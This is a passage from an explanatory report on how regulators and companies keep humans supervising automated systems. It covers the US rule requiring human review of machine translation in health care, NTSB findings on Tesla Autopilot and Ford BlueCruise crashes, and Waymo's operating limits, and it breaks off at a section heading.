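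US regulators required a human to correct translations and did not restrict how the source text was written. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act (2010) prohibits discrimination in health programmes, including against people with limited English. *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025) puts the number of people with limited English in the United States at more than 25.6 million. The rules cover almost every hospital, clinic and insurer, mostly because these organisations receive federal money.

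The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added the current requirement on machine translation in 2024. Its text, in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation in any of three situations:

- the text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care;
- accuracy is essential;
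- the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

The translator must be proficient in both written languages, able to translate accurately and impartially with any specialised vocabulary, and bound by professional ethics, so a bilingual receptionist doesn't automatically qualify. An older Slator article quotes HHS as accepting automated translation of written documents only if a qualified translator had reviewed it and edited it as needed, but the 2024 version lets simple, unimportant text go out unreviewed. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* covers the proposal that led to the present wording.

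In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi voided the provisions of the 2024 rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity, but the translation requirement survived. The rule's other provisions remain in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), and HHS (2026) announced in June that the rule's core protections were still in effect. The translation requirement was still in the federal code on 20 July 2026.

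HHS has also changed how it judges discrimination under Title VI, an older civil rights law that covers many of the same organisations. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule that removes the test of whether a policy harms one group more than another. As written, the duty to have critical translations reviewed doesn't depend on that test, because a hospital meets it by having a translator check the text. But the change might affect how actively HHS pursues complaints about language access.

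### What the reviewer has to catch

The requirement depends on staff recognising which texts need review. A nurse who pastes a few lines about a new dose into a free translation app may think of them as a quick message, even though accuracy is essential. Nothing like ClearCheck stops the message from going out. A hospital could add a similar check by limiting staff to a translation tool that holds any text mentioning medicines, consent or payment until a translator approves it.

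Even when a text reaches a translator, the regulation doesn't specify how long the review should take or how many errors it should catch. A qualified translator who spends two minutes on a page would seemingly meet the requirement as well as one who spends half an hour. HHS justified the requirement by citing errors in machine translation. According to Slator, HHS's literature review found that error rates in every study were too high for actual use. The proposal dates from 2022, so those studies came before today's language models. High error rates in unreviewed translations are a good reason to want a reviewer, but they don't show how many errors the reviewer will catch.

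A reviewer can spot a garbled phrase or a sentence that breaks off from the translation alone, but can find other errors only by comparing it with the original. If "do not stop taking these tablets" loses its "not", the sentence is still grammatical. Because language models write fluently, a larger share of their remaining errors can probably be found only by comparison, which is the danger Bar-Hillel saw in smooth output.

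Fluent errors don't necessarily make the final document worse, however. Gross calculates that a translation with 98 percent of its words right has about five errors on a double-spaced page. If a reviewer caught 90 percent of them, one error would remain every two pages. A better system that got 99.9 percent of the words right would make one error every four pages. Even if the reviewer became complacent and caught nothing, the patient's document would contain half as many errors.

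This comparison treats all errors as equally harmful, which they aren't. A patient who gets a garbled instruction may well phone the clinic, but one who gets a clear instruction to take the wrong dose has no reason to. So the better system is safer only if its few remaining errors are not much more dangerous than the many it eliminated. A hospital could test its reviewers by planting errors in some drafts, including missing negatives and changed doses, and counting how many the reviewers find before the drafts go to patients.

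Doctors are less able than translators to catch these errors because most of them can't read the translation. A doctor who doesn't know Vietnamese can't tell whether a polished Vietnamese discharge letter is accurate. Having a machine translate the letter back into English is only a partial check, since the second translation may hide an error in the first by correcting it, or may introduce a new one.

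### Controlled writing with language models

Most of Caterpillar's grammar rules existed because KANT's parser was weak. A current language model can handle "when starting the engine", so there is little reason to forbid the phrase for machine translation. In 1999, Mitamura hoped that software would one day rewrite ordinary English into controlled English and leave the author only to confirm the meaning, but also recognized that a program able to do this for any sentence wouldn't need controlled English to translate it. Language models can now largely translate without controlled English, although simple sentences and consistent names for parts still help the people who read the manuals.

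The questions about meaning are harder to replace, because sometimes the answer isn't in the text. For example, a discharge instruction might read "Stop the tablets if you feel dizzy and call the clinic." This could mean that the patient should call only if they feel dizzy, or that they should call in any case. A model will often guess correctly which the doctor meant, but unless its developers design it to request clarification, it may write one version in fluent Vietnamese without flagging the ambiguity. A translator reviewing the letter could make the same guess and see nothing wrong.

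A hospital could keep this part of Caterpillar's system without restricting anyone's vocabulary. Before translating, the software would look for instructions with two plausible meanings and show both in English to the doctor, who would choose the right one. The doctor can do this in seconds, and more reliably than anyone who sees the text later. The questions would have to be few, since irrelevant ones irritated Caterpillar's writers and doctors have less time. The regulation would still require a qualified translator to review the Vietnamese, but that translator would be working from an instruction with one meaning.

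## Tesla Autopilot: an attentive driver instead of enforced limits

The human reviewer of Tesla's Autopilot is the driver, who has far less time to catch a mistake than a hospital's translator. Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines Autosteer, which holds the lane, with a cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. Tesla told drivers which roads Autopilot was for and relied on them to follow the advice. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes, has argued since 2017 that the car should enforce those limits. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator that can demand a recall, declined for years to make carmakers build in such enforcement.

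### The Williston crash

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, hit a semitrailer that was turning left across its path. The car passed under the trailer and lost its roof, and the driver died. The highway had two lanes each way and an earth median, but vehicles could also cross it from side roads, whereas they can enter and leave a limited-access road only by ramps. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the owner's manual said to use Autosteer "only on highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver." Another passage explained that Tesla meant roads with entry and exit ramps, but a driver might reasonably think a road called US Highway 27A qualified.

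The trip lasted 41 minutes, and Autopilot was on for 37 of them. During those 37 minutes, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven messages telling the driver to hold the wheel and followed six of them with a chime, but touching the wheel was enough to restart the sequence. Hands on the wheel are a poor measure of attention, so these figures don't show how long the driver was looking away. The NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other, yet the Tesla's driver neither braked nor steered, which is clearer evidence of inattention. Autopilot didn't brake either, because Tesla had not designed it to detect crossing traffic.

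Investigators divided Tesla's restrictions into hard ones, which the software imposed, and soft ones, which were only written down. Autopilot would not switch on unless the driver wore a seat belt. It also capped the car's speed according to the type of road, at 5 mph above the limit on undivided roads and at 90 mph on US-27A. So the software already acted on information about the road, but Tesla didn't use that information to decide whether Autopilot should be available.

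The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on automation, and found that Autopilot's design had contributed to the overreliance. It concluded that drivers would keep misusing such systems unless the systems restricted their own operation. It asked Tesla and five other carmakers to add safeguards limiting Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for (H-17-41), and asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that carmakers had done so (H-17-38). It also asked the carmakers for a better way to sense whether drivers were paying attention (H-17-42).

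### What Tesla answered

The other five companies told the NTSB what they planned to do, but Tesla had still not officially replied four years later, according to a letter from the board's chair to Elon Musk reported in *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (Krisher, 2021). Tesla had, however, explained its position to NTSB investigators during their inquiry into a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California. Its statement appears in the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020). Tesla said that under SAE International's standard, limits on the design domain don't apply to Level 2 systems "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment." It added that Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive and ready to take control.

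There is a good case for this view. A Level 2 feature assists someone who is already driving and can see fog, roadworks or a school bus that a map doesn't show. Carmakers have long relied on drivers to judge where to use ordinary cruise control. A block based on road type would also be crude, since it would forbid Autopilot on an empty divided road with one farm track and permit it on a motorway in heavy rain. Tesla could also fairly say that SAE International's standard didn't require a Level 2 system to enforce its own limits.

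The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) points out that the standard treats the domain of a Level 2 system as limited, and that Tesla had published Autopilot's limits in its own manual. Tesla and the board disagreed over who should enforce those limits. Tesla relied on drivers to do it, which works only if they stay attentive, and research on automation complacency gave the board good reason to doubt that they would.

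Tesla was well placed to test this, because its cars recorded steering force and whether Autopilot was on. The NTSB asked for any analysis of how drivers behaved while using Autopilot. Tesla's lawyers replied that the company had none, and that it based its views on engineering experience, complaints, social media, service visits and reviews of incidents. In 2020 the NTSB classified Tesla's response to H-17-41 as unacceptable. A letter from the NTSB (2021) still listed the other five carmakers' responses as acceptable.

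### Mountain View and Delray Beach

Two more fatal crashes show what a limit on road types would and would not have done.

| | Williston, 2016 | Mountain View, 2018 | Delray Beach, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Divided highway with crossing traffic | Motorway with exits on both sides and faded lane markings | Divided highway with 34 side roads and driveways in five miles |
| Speed at impact | 74 mph (limit 65) | 71 mph (limit 65) | 69 mph (limit 55) |
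| Autopilot's failure | Did not detect a crossing truck | Steered out of its lane towards a barrier | Did not respond to a crossing truck |
| Hands on the wheel | Detected for 25 seconds in 37 minutes | None detected in the last 6 seconds | None detected in the last 7.7 seconds |
| Would a limit on road types have blocked Autopilot? | Yes | Probably not | Yes |

The Delray Beach crash closely resembled the one in Williston. A truck failed to yield while crossing US Highway 441, and a Tesla Model 3 went under its trailer. The driver took this road to work every day, and had seemed vigilant with Autopilot on when a family member was in the car. Autosteer came on 9.9 seconds before impact, and about two seconds later the car stopped detecting hands on the wheel. At that speed the first warning would have come after about 25 seconds, so the attention check could not have helped. The NTSB concluded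 that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

Within seconds, this driver broke the one condition Tesla had set, on a road the manual excluded. The same thing had happened in Williston nearly three years earlier. If Tesla had limited Autopilot by road type, the driver would have had to steer. The crash might still have happened, since people also miss trucks when driving unaided, but the driver could not have relied on Autopilot. The NTSB listed Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot's use as a contributing factor, along with NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking such limits.

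The Mountain View crash is a harder case for the board's position, because US-101 was a divided motorway with no crossing traffic, and any simple check of road type would have allowed Autopilot there. About six seconds before the impact, Autosteer lost track of the lane and steered the Model X left, into the triangle of pavement between the motorway and an exit. The cruise control no longer detected a car ahead and began accelerating towards its set speed of 75 mph. The driver, who was probably playing a game on a phone, did not react. In the previous 15 minutes, the car had given no warning to put hands on the wheel. It hit a crash cushion that another collision had flattened 11 days earlier. The NTSB thought the driver would probably have survived if California had repaired the cushion.

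Autopilot could have ruled out this stretch of road only by judging the lane markings. The notice that drivers accepted before using Autosteer excluded faded or ambiguous markings, but the software would switch on wherever it could detect any. Koopman's question about how faded is too faded applies here, because the software accepted markings that were too faded and registered no problem. Better attention checks would have helped more at Mountain View than a map of permitted roads. The board had asked for both in 2017, and Ford's BlueCruise later combined them.

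### Why NHTSA held back

NHTSA opened an investigation of Autopilot after the Williston crash and closed it in January 2017 without finding a defect. The NTSB later objected that NHTSA had described how Tesla checked that drivers' hands were on the wheel but hadn't tested whether the check kept drivers attentive. It also objected that NHTSA hadn't measured how many drivers used Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for.

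In June 2020 NHTSA (2020) declined to develop the verification method the board had asked for in H-17-38. It wrote that a driving system's domain has many dimensions, including speed, weather, light, traffic and road condition, and that Level 2 systems differed widely and could be changed overnight by a software update. US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which by law must be objective and practicable. NHTSA doubted that anyone could write such a standard to cover every system. A car that worked only on mapped roads would also be hard to test on a track. Above all, NHTSA argued that drivers of these cars were supposed to be paying attention. It also declined to open a new defect investigation of Autopilot, but kept the right to act if it found an unreasonable risk.

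These are good reasons not to attempt a single test of every condition, but weaker reasons not to check road type, the limit that mattered in two of the three crashes. An inspector could drive a car onto a highway with crossing traffic and see whether the system switched on. Because NHTSA meant to act only after it saw a defect, it would usually learn about a missing limit from crashes, which was why the NTSB called the approach misguided.

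### The 2023 recall

NHTSA changed its approach after a series of Teslas on Autopilot crashed into emergency vehicles or at other first-responder scenes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was reportedly in use. The agency excluded 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was unrelated or not fully engaged, or the evidence was unclear. In 211 of the rest, the Tesla hit something in front of it, and 14 people died in those crashes.

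Investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of these frontal crashes. It had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten in 19. In the crashes where investigators could also tell how the driver responded, 82 percent of drivers braked in the last second or not at all. This is strong evidence that inattentive drivers were failing to prevent avoidable crashes. The catch rate can't be calculated from this data, because drivers who noticed a hazard and braked in time don't appear in crash records.

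NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for pairing a weak check on drivers' attention with a system that could operate very widely. When a driver tried to adjust the steering by hand, Autopilot switched its steering off, whereas other cars let the driver steer and then resumed. Tesla's design discourages the small corrections that keep a supervisor involved.

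In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. Tesla conceded in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse." NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five problems and the change Tesla made for each. One problem was that drivers could engage Autopilot off the highway. Tesla still allowed this but made the attention checks stricter as the car approached traffic lights and similar controls. It thus responded to a problem of scope with more supervision, consistent with what it had told the NTSB. Tesla also increased monitoring just after a driver switched Autopilot on, enlarged the warnings on some models, suspended repeat offenders from using Autopilot for a week, and offered a simpler way to switch it on and off. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows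 that nearly 99 percent of the cars had the changes by January 2026.

NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists among its reasons 20 crashes in cars that already had the changes. Nine were frontal collisions of the kind the recall was meant to reduce. When NHTSA tested cars with the cabin camera covered, it found no difference in when the warnings began under the old and new software. The simpler controls were off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change the setting while driving. These findings were preliminary. The 20 crashes show that the recall did not eliminate the risk, but without a mileage figure they can't show whether the recall reduced it.

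### Full Self-Driving in 2026

Tesla's more ambitious product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, follows a route, changes lanes, turns and parks while the driver watches. It is also meant for streets with junctions and traffic lights, so a limit like the one the NTSB wanted for Autopilot would exclude much less of what FSD does. Drivers must catch a wider range of mistakes than with Autopilot. In September 2026, Tesla also began a small commercial service in Austin with its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals for a supervisor to use, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

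Some of the mistakes NHTSA has investigated leave a driver very little time to react. In October 2025 it opened an investigation covering 2.88 million cars with FSD. According to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), the regulator had 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights and changing into oncoming lanes, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle. A year earlier, NHTSA had opened an investigation of about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility. Poor visibility can still limit a system meant to work on almost any road, and it also makes the driver a worse supervisor. In March 2026 NHTSA moved an investigation of FSD to an engineering analysis. According to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026), this stage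 typically comes before a possible recall.

Fatal crashes have continued. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a New Jersey crash in which a Tesla crossed into oncoming traffic and killed a man. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added three more from federal filings. The published records are redacted, so outsiders can't easily judge what the system did or whether the driver had time to respond. The many cases NHTSA set aside in its earlier review show that engagement alone doesn't establish that the system caused a crash.

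No published figures yet allow a fair comparison between supervised Teslas and ordinary driving. In its crash rates, Tesla usually counts only crashes severe enough to fire an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or a similar device. NHTSA found that only 18 percent of crashes reported to the police in 2021 set off an airbag. If Tesla counted only airbag crashes, its rate would be less than a fifth of the police-reported rate for the same driving. Tesla also misses some severe crashes, because a car can't report one if it has no mobile signal or the impact breaks its antenna.

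Comparing Tesla's crash counts with other carmakers' can be unfair to Tesla. Most of the others learn of a crash only when a customer makes a claim, so Tesla may report more crashes because its cars transmit more data. NHTSA therefore did not base its finding on raw counts. In October 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) opened an audit of Tesla's crash reports. Many had arrived several months or more after the crash, so recent totals may be too low.

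Better figures may exist, because in 2024 NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles its cars had driven with and without Autopilot. It requested monthly figures from before the recall and weekly figures from after it, separating cars that had the recall's changes from those that didn't. Combined with a complete count of crashes, those figures could show whether stricter supervision helped. To compare Autopilot with unaided driving, analysts would also have to compare similar roads, because motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets with or without Autopilot.

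## Ford BlueCruise: road limits and a monitored driver together

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system with both safeguards the NTSB wanted from Tesla. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel only on highways that Ford has approved, and a camera checks whether they are watching the road. In early 2024, two cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles on approved highways eight days apart, killing three people. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked or steered away. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs both crashes.

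### Two modes and a camera

BlueCruise keeps the car in its lane, holds a chosen speed and slows down behind slower traffic. Its hands-free mode works at up to 80 mph on roads that Ford calls Blue Zones. These are limited-access highways that have detailed maps and whose lane widths and curves fall within set limits. On most other roads with suitable lane markings, drivers can use a second mode that requires hands on the wheel and works at up to 113 mph. These limits restrict hands-free driving much more than they restrict automated steering. The NTSB praised the road limits because they don't depend on drivers obeying a manual.

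The camera sits on the steering column, and software sorts the driver's gaze into zones such as the windscreen, the instrument panel and the central screen. Only the windscreen counts as watching the road. If the driver looks elsewhere, the car responds in stages:

1. After five continuous seconds it shows a message, usually with a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, where the message appears, the chime waits another three seconds.
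2. If the driver still doesn't look up, it sounds a continuous alarm and adds a warning that the driver can feel.
3. Finally it brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it can't detect the lane lines.

A 0.2-second glance at the road normally restarts the five-second timer. But a camera still measures attention more directly than Autopilot's check for hands on the wheel.

### San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at about 75 mph in the centre lane of Interstate 10, where the limit was 70. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. Investigators couldn't determine why, but its driver's blood alcohol level was nearly four times the Texas legal limit. The road was straight, dry and lit, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. Another driver had changed lanes to avoid the Honda seconds earlier.

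The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. The car's records show how the driver's attention moved:

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 seconds | The car warns the driver after at least five seconds of looking away |
| About 12 seconds | The Honda comes into view, 1,300 feet ahead |
| 8 seconds | The car gives a second warning, again after at least five seconds of looking away |
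| Last 5 seconds | The driver looks at the screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2 |
| Impact | The Ford hits the Honda at 74.7 mph, killing its driver |

The NTSB calculates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before impact. The period was slightly longer than 30 seconds, because a warning at 29 seconds means the driver had looked away at least 34 seconds before impact.

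When the second warning came, the Ford was still nearly 900 feet from the Honda, much more than it needed to stop. The driver apparently looked up, since the warnings didn't escalate, but then went back to the screen. None of the later glances at the screen lasted more than 1.6 seconds, so the timer never came close to five seconds. The software classified the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds, with medium to high confidence, but the driver told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

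### Philadelphia

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Mach-E was travelling at about 72 mph in the left lane of Interstate 95, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in that lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra while its driver was getting out and the Prius driver was standing beside it, killing them both.

The NTSB estimates that the Ford driver's blood alcohol level was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice the legal limit of 0.08. A blood test also found cannabis, which may have worsened the impairment. Yet the software classified the driver, with high confidence, as looking through the windscreen for all of the last five seconds. An image from two seconds before impact shows the driver holding a dark, phone-like object at the top of the steering wheel. Records show no call or text at that moment,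 but investigators couldn't examine the phone for other activity, so phone use is likely but not certain.

Investigators then tested whether the camera could make this mistake. They seated a volunteer in another Mach-E, in the same position as the driver in the image, and asked the volunteer to look at a phone held in the same place. Whether the phone was upright or sideways, the software recorded the volunteer as looking through the windscreen. The camera pointed at the driver's face and couldn't see an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

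This crash would have been harder to avoid than the one in San Antonio. Another car had just swerved around the stopped vehicles and may have blocked the driver's view of them until late. With a clear view, the driver would have had about five seconds to see the Elantra when traveling at 71 mph, or nearly eight at 45 mph. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver traveling at the speed limit would probably have had time to at least start avoiding it.

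### What the road limits left out

Ford defined the hands-free domain mainly by geography, and both crashes happened inside it. In Philadelphia the roadworks had narrowed the lanes from 12 feet to 11, which was still wide enough for hands-free driving. Closed lanes usually switch off hands-free driving, but a lower speed limit alone does not. The car had an optional cruise control feature that follows posted limits, but BlueCruise worked without it, and the NTSB inferred from the car's speed that it was off. Drivers could also set the feature to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph, which would have allowed 65 mph in the work zone.

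A more serious gap concerned stationary vehicles. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this because sensors looking far ahead can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and braking suddenly and needlessly endangers the traffic behind. That concern is reasonable, but hands-free mode worked at up to 80 mph, so between 65 and 80 a driver could have both hands off the wheel when the cruise control would not slow down for a car already stopped in the lane. The owner's manual didn't mention the 65 mph threshold.

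Automatic emergency braking, a separate system that brakes hard before a collision, was supposed to work at any speed above 3 mph. But it braked only when radar and camera data together strongly indicated a real obstacle. In Philadelphia, the sensors detected the stationary Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0, and braking required 5. Emergency braking didn't activate in San Antonio either. Ford told investigators it would not expect current systems of this type to respond to a stationary vehicle at night and at high speed. The driver was therefore the only dependable safeguard against this hazard. Drivers could also switch emergency braking off while using BlueCruise, though neither of these drivers had.

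Ford could have limited the domain by speed and darkness as well as by map, for example by lowering the maximum hands-free speed at night. This would have made BlueCruise less useful, since a 65 mph cap would have been below the limit on Interstate 10. Even below 65 mph, the cruise control brakes only if its sensors recognise the obstacle. But a lower speed would have given the driver more time. The NTSB concluded that Ford's warning and braking systems would have been more likely to help in Philadelphia at 45 mph, which was closer to the speeds at which they had done well in tests.

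### Why both safeguards failed together

Darkness and high speed weakened both safeguards, making a stopped car harder for the sensors to recognise and leaving the driver less time to notice it and react. If the safeguards had failed independently, they would rarely have failed at the same moment.

Stopped cars are also rare on an open highway. Drivers don't expect them, and Ford had set its system to avoid braking for false alarms. In a laboratory study that the NTSB cites, people watched brief clips of road scenes, only 1 percent of which contained a hazard. They missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 percent of the time. The San Antonio driver's last three glances at the road, none longer than 0.4 seconds, gave the driver little chance of noticing an unexpected hazard.

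The road limits may also have made the driver's job harder. Ford approved highways without crossing traffic or sharp bends, where BlueCruise needs little help. This removes many dangerous situations, but also many of the small failures that would remind a driver to pay attention. Research cited by the NTSB suggests that drivers pay less attention in situations they consider less risky. Multiplying the two safeguards' separate failure rates would therefore understate how often they fail together.

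Ford also did not connect the safeguards so that one could compensate for the other. The camera system let drivers look away for five seconds, whether they were in a work zone at night or on an open road in daylight. The software could have shortened that time when drivers needed to be most attentive, such as when the car was going too fast for its cruise control to respond to a stopped vehicle.

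Two crashes can't show how often the combination prevents a collision, and the wider evidence is limited. The NTSB cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, that found no lower crash rates in cars with Level 2 systems than in similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. Funk (2026), in *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer*, reports that the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, called hands-free driving convenient but no improvement in safety. But the IIHS study covered Nissans and BMWs from 2013 to 2019, so its findings may not apply to BlueCruise.

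Ford's own crash count is no better a guide because Ford, like most of Tesla's rivals, seldom learns of crashes from the cars. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes under NHTSA's rules for Level 2 systems, while Tesla reported 2,439. Ford found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB.

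### What the NTSB asked for

The recommendations cover both safeguards, as well as the missing data:

| Recipient | Request |
|---|---|
| Ford | Warn drivers about repeated short glances away, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone, and time warnings to minimise looking away |
| Ford | Keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and limit speeding according to the system's abilities, the traffic and the road |
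| NHTSA | Require driver monitoring in all new Level 2 cars that meets similar standards |
| NHTSA | Require these cars to record how their automation was working and to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes |
| Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds based on what the whole system can handle |

The requests to Ford and NHTSA apply only to new cars. The NTSB also listed hands-free driving in work zones with reduced speed limits among BlueCruise's deficiencies, but it asked Ford to control speed there rather than block the feature. The NTSB (2026) asked all three recipients to reply within 90 days, in letters dated 14 April.

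In a statement to CarPro, Ford said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and promised to consider the recommendations seriously. The NTSB did find that both cars were in good mechanical condition. But the system left a dangerous gap even when it worked as intended, because Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at these speeds and the monitor to accept very short glances.

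Ford also called alcohol impairment "a key factor in these incidents." This is true of the driver in Philadelphia, but in San Antonio the police found no sign of intoxication in the Ford's driver. The Honda's driver had been drinking, which might explain why the Honda was in the lane but not why the Ford's driver failed to see it.

Both cars had the original version of BlueCruise. According to CBT News, the NTSB concluded that the crashes would still have happened with an updated version. Better emergency braking should help more. From September 2029, a federal standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and about 90 mph, they must at least start braking. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph would slow to about 39 mph before impact if it started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph.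 By one estimate, this would cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 percent to less than 1 percent.

### Stricter tests in Europe

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, already has criteria for several of the weaknesses the NTSB found. Manufacturers need to meet these criteria for a top rating, but the criteria are not law.

| | BlueCruise in the two cars | Euro NCAP's criteria |
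|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | No warning | Detection after a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road needed to restart the count | Usually 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds for repeated looks away |
| Phone near the top of the steering wheel | Counted as watching the road | Must detect phone use |

The comparison is slightly unfair to Ford, because the NTSB applied the October 2025 version of the criteria to 2022 models. The IIHS and *Consumer Reports* had rated BlueCruise favourably against other Level 2 systems. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024, and extended the requirement to all new cars in July 2026. The United States has no equivalent rule.

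The phone criterion directly addresses the monitor's mistake in Philadelphia. Whether the European criteria would have prevented the San Antonio crash is less clear. A three-second limit would have triggered the second warning at least two seconds earlier, but the driver still had time to stop when the actual warning came. The limit on repeated glances might have triggered another warning, depending on whether the driver had looked at the road for two full seconds between earlier glances away. Investigators couldn't establish this because the detailed record of the driver's gaze covered only the last five seconds.

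A stricter gaze monitor might not have stopped the Philadelphia driver either, since a drunk driver can look straight at the road and still fail to react. Ford's camera wasn't designed to detect impairment. The NTSB therefore repeated an earlier request for all new cars to have technology that detects alcohol impairment and prevents or limits driving. Congress had told the Department of Transportation to issue a rule on such technology by November 2024. When the NTSB published its report in March 2026, NHTSA expected to finish analysing public comments in November 2026 and had set no date for a rule.

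## Waymo: no driver, but a limited area

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. Tesla and Ford rely on a human driver, but Waymo relies on limiting where and when its cars drive, and on the cars stopping safely when they can't continue. On city streets, its cars have a much better crash record than human drivers. Many of their worst mistakes have happened at the edge of those limits, or within them in situations Waymo hadn't prepared the cars for.

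### Setting the limits

Waymo sets much of its operating domain through the maps its cars use. Each car must stay inside a boundary called a geofence, and only cars that Waymo has approved for freeways may drive on them. Waymo also restricts or suspends service in bad weather. In April 2026, it combined these limits by excluding faster roads when and where they were likely to flood.

Because Waymo owns its fleet, it can enforce a limit far more easily than a carmaker that has sold its cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo wrote, states that the company applied the flood restriction to all 3,791 affected cars on the day of the incident that prompted the restriction.

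A car can detect other limits only on the road, and then it needs a fallback, usually a minimum-risk manoeuvre. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) describes this as a way of reaching a minimum-risk condition, often by slowing to a controlled stop. The manoeuvre does not guarantee that condition, because a car can complete it and still end up somewhere dangerous.

### From Phoenix to freeways and airports

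Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then in San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited scale, Austin in 2024. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reports that Waymo was the first company to offer driverless taxi rides on American freeways, initially in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. It later added freeways in Miami and Austin. By June 2026 it had also begun serving airports and unified its service area in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Waymo (2026). In November it was operating in 15 metropolitan areas.

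Waymo expands in steps, including closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). During tests with a safety driver at the wheel, a car has both a limited domain and a human reviewer. Since April 2018, California has allowed companies with the right permits to test and deploy cars without a driver. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles requires companies that are testing to report each year how often safety drivers took control because of a technology failure or other concern.

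A low count of takeovers in these reports could mean better software or a less attentive safety driver, since a nervous one takes over often. Safety drivers can also stop paying attention entirely. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a January 2026 crash in Atlanta involving a car from another company, May Mobility. The safety driver fell asleep with a hand on the steering wheel, and the hand kept the car from steering, so the car hit a fire hydrant.

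Waymo tests new driverless software against its published criteria before releasing it. It also prepares a safety case, which is a formal argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo itself judges whether the risk is reasonable, although in California the DMV can restrict its permit.

Crash counts can't be an entry requirement, because they accumulate too slowly. Where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles. A fleet that was only as safe as those drivers would still have a 5 percent chance of covering about 14 million miles without such a crash. So each time Waymo enters a new kind of place, it has to start carrying passengers long before its crash record there can show much about its safety.

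### How the crash record compares with human driving

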